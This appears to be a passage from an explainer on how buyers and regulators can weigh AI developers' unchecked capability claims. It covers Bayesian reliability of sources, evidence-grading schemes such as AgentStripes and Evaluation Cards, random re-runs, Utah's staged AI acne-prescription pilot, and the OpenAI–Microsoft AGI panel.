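Before combining their sources, the partners should group those that share a harness, test items or an origin, and count each group as roughly one source. If they can do one more check, they should choose one that could fail for different reasons than the checks they already have. For example, if they have a benchmark score, they would learn more from a blind trial on the practice's own past jobs than from running the benchmark again.

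### Learning how far to trust a source

So far the partners have had to guess how reliable the developer is. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), modelled sources whose reliability is uncertain and can be learned. In a simple version, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports a pass with probability a, whatever the facts are. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of

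(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))

Suppose the partners begin with r = 0.5 and think that an unreliable developer would report a pass half the time. They then hear from the developer and from the outside evaluator, which they already know is sound.

| Stage | Probability that the model is capable | Probability that the developer is reliable | Ratio of a pass the developer reports on its next model |
|---|---|---|---|
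| Before any report | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| After the developer's pass | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| After an outside pass as well | 0.92 | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| After an outside fail instead | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

When the developer reports a pass, the partners at first trust the developer less, because they thought the claim was probably false and only an unreliable developer would make a false claim. Their trust then rises above its starting level if the outside evaluator agrees, and falls almost to zero if the evaluator disagrees. A regulator that sees the same developers every year could use a record of such results to decide whose next claim needs the most checking.

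An unreliable developer may be worse than random and announce a pass every time. Then even a fully confirmed pass can't raise trust above 0.5, because reliable and unreliable developers would both have reported it. A regulator can identify such developers only when a model fails, so it should give more credit for an admitted failure than for a long run of confirmed successes.

A developer can also be reliable about one kind of claim but not another. For example, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's exam scores for GLM-5.2 but contradicted Z.ai's broader claim about coding. A regulator that kept one reliability score for Z.ai would have trusted the coding claim too much after checking the exams. Regulators should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of claim.

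### What existing schemes do with an unchecked claim

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI puts its overall assessment, its own results and the developer's claims in separate rows of the same table. If Z.ai published nothing on a subject, such as cybersecurity, CAISI notes that in the table. If a claim conflicts with CAISI's results, CAISI explains how in a comment. This layout makes disagreements and omissions easy to find, and any buyer could copy it in a spreadsheet. But the table has no rule for weighing the rows. An unchecked claim would get its own row like any other, and a hurried reader might give it as much weight as a measurement.

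*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) also grades the evidence. It rates how well an AI agent is built, for example whether the agent can run forever or take serious actions without approval. Assessors rate 40 such features from 0 to 3 and separately record the basis for each rating.

A developer's declaration counts as evidence level E1, code as E2, and the developer's integrity-checked runs as E3. A published test suite that others can rerun is E4, and testing independent of both developer and assessor is E5b. An excellent safeguard that is described only in the manual would score 3 at E1. The scheme converts the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", but documents and code alone can't earn more than two.

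An unchecked claim thus has some value, up to a limit. That limit is less strict than it looks, because a developer could in principle reach six stripes with a test suite that others can rerun, even if no one has. Only the seventh stripe requires independent testing. Developers may also assess themselves, as long as they label the result as such.

When Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documents, 17 earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 were "undetermined" because the AI models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. This category is worth copying because an untested model is different from one that failed. The results also depended heavily on what the judges saw. When the judging was repeated with the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but with different evidence only 11 of 22 did.

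The architects could borrow the scheme's two columns and write "draws dimensioned plans: strong, according to the developer only". However, the scheme isn't intended for deciding whether to deploy an agent, and it doesn't measure how well the agent does its job.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers scores from many places and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacks at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on how much text the model may produce. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

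Some of those settings may be in documents the tool did not capture, but a buyer who wants to rerun a published test will usually have to write to the developer first.

Outsiders also seldom check one another's numbers. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of them. In a broader count of everything reported by more than one party, the figure was 7.2%.

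Chance explains part of the disagreement. Two honestly reported runs, each with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, would differ by more than 5 points about 16% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to produce 52%, and different settings are the most obvious explanation. Evaluation Cards would label an unchecked self-report as coming from the developer and list the missing settings, but it assigns no grade by design, so the buyer still has to decide how much to discount the claim.

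### Random re-runs

A regulator that can't check every claim can check a random sample. Raza and colleagues propose that each organisation submit its scores with the settings used and uncertainty estimates. An independent reviewer would read every submission, and another evaluator would rerun 2% of them and flag any result outside the reported margin of error.

The sample is supposed to include every organisation at least once per cycle, with the other re-runs concentrated on scores close to a safety limit. But a 2% sample can reach every organisation only if they file at least 50 results each on average. If 40 organisations file 25 results each, 2% of the total is 20 re-runs, enough for only half of them.

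A 2% chance of a check also deters very little without a large penalty. Suppose a false report earns the developer $1 million. If someone reruns the test, the developer loses that money and pays a fine. At 2%, cheating is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $49 million. At 20%, the rate in the Gujarat pollution experiment, that threshold falls to $4 million. The proposal sends discrepancies to a governing body for resolution, but a regulator would need to add consequences that a large company would notice.

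Re-running a test cannot reveal that the test was a misleading choice. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce the conflict of interest in self-evaluation without removing it.

| Scheme | Treatment of a self-report that nobody has checked |
|---|---|
| CAISI's report | Appears beside CAISI's own results, with no stated weight |
| AgentStripes | Counts as the weakest kind of positive evidence, and can't earn a high level |
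| Evaluation Cards | Carries a label naming the developer as its source and a list of missing settings |
| Vector Institute proposal | Enters the record after a reviewer reads the supporting documents, with a small chance of a re-run |

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Utah is letting a company earn looser supervision by working under close supervision first. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began offering AI-written acne prescriptions to adults in the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The system can choose from only eight creams and gels,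 so most mistakes should do little harm.

NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that, in internal tests before the pilot, its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser mentioned more than 10,000 test cases and described the pilot as "just a chance to do it live". Utah treated these claims as a reason to run the pilot, and the pilot's reviews produce new evidence.

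The state's permission adds almost nothing to the case for the product. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) suspends some rules for twelve months, adopts the company's own safety protocol, and states that it is not an endorsement.

The first hundred patients will give the state only limited evidence. If the doctors agree with the AI in 96 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. Rare harms will be harder to find. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 patients included no such case.

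Each stage needs a pass mark as well as a number of patients. According to a Utah Department of Commerce page comparing the state's pilots, Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach over 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. A system whose true rate of agreement with doctors was 96% would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first stage. This doesn't mean that Nolla's system is worse than Legion's, because doctors have more room to disagree about a new acne treatment than about renewing an existing drug.

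Two Utah-licensed doctors review every prescription in the first stage, and Nolla must report how often they agree with the AI, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If those doctors see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, their judgment isn't fully independent of it, and they may approve a cream they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The state could give some of the photographs and medical histories to a doctor who hasn't seen the recommendation, and compare that doctor's choice with the AI's. It should also restart the count of reviews if Nolla makes a major change to its model, since the earlier reviews would be of a different system.

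An earlier pilot shows why qualified outsiders should help design the stages. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned late of the state's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, and recommended suspending the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Both points are valid, because the reviews protected patients at that stage and the board was questioning a plan to relax them later.

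The state kept the programme and dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other new pilots, one for repeat prescriptions and one for pelvic-floor exercises. Utah has also kept more control over the next step in both, since each company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay.

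Staged permission works well when errors are mild, visible and reversible. The architects could use it by checking every AI-drawn plan for the first 100 jobs, then a random sample. Staged permission would be a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the first failure might be a catastrophe.

### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a gate for a much vaguer claim, that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights under the companies' partnership depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could once decide this, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

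On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft has almost certainly gone. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process had not changed, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal in which its payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers from that phrase that the clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it has gone. OpenAI's announcement does not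 mention the independent panel, but Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that it no longer exists.

The panel would have solved one serious problem, because OpenAI could no longer have ended its payments by approving its own claim. But even an independent panel needs a definition to apply. Willison recalls a 2024 report by The Information that the companies' earlier contract counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. To apply that definition, a panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI.

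Other definitions would have led to other verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Definitions based on replacing workers gave no clear answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another person might reach different results, but even better evidence couldn't settle the claim while "AGI" has several meanings.

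For this reason, Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. Having an outside panel settles only who certifies. The two companies had written the contract's definition themselves, and under the October terms OpenAI decided when to make a declaration.

The companies eventually found a simpler solution and stopped making the payments depend on AGI. Other decision-makers can sometimes do the same. The architects could pay a developer for each floor plan they accept, instead of paying a bonus when its model reaches "expert level".

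### Who pays for the checking

Outside tests burden small developers most. A $40,000 evaluation would take 8% of the income from a product that earns $500,000, but less than 0.01% from one that earns $500 million. If approval requires an outside test, a developer that can't pay for one can't win approval, however good its model is. Such a requirement could therefore leave the market to large companies.

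The amount of checking should depend on the stakes. If a capable model would save the architects $50,000 and an incapable one would cost them $150,000, the sound outside test is worth at most about $10,500 once the model has passed the developer's test, and the version with poor elicitation only about $2,000. Spending more than a test is worth would be wasteful even for a rich buyer. But a hundred practices with the same question could share a $100,000 evaluation for $1,000 each, so public or pooled testing can make sense even when no single customer would pay for it.

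Some useful evidence takes very little effort to provide. A developer already knows the settings it used and can publish them in minutes. Reuel and colleagues designed their tool to collect information from existing records because new forms duplicate work and people tend not to fill them in.

Staged trials also spread the expense. A dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300, so reviewing Nolla's first 100 prescriptions would cost $15,000 to $30,000 if each review took as long as a visit, but reviews should be much shorter.

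Small developers also have the most to gain from outside tests, because buyers have no record of confirmed results for a newcomer. Exempting them would save them the fee, but buyers would still give less weight to the passing results they report, even when those reports are honest.

Making every test free would encourage developers to bluff. A regulator could instead charge a fee and refund it to developers whose models pass. With a $20,000 fee and the partners' test, a developer with an incapable model would lose $18,000 on average, and one with a capable model would lose only $2,000. A small company would still have to pay the $20,000 up front, so the regulator might lend it the money.
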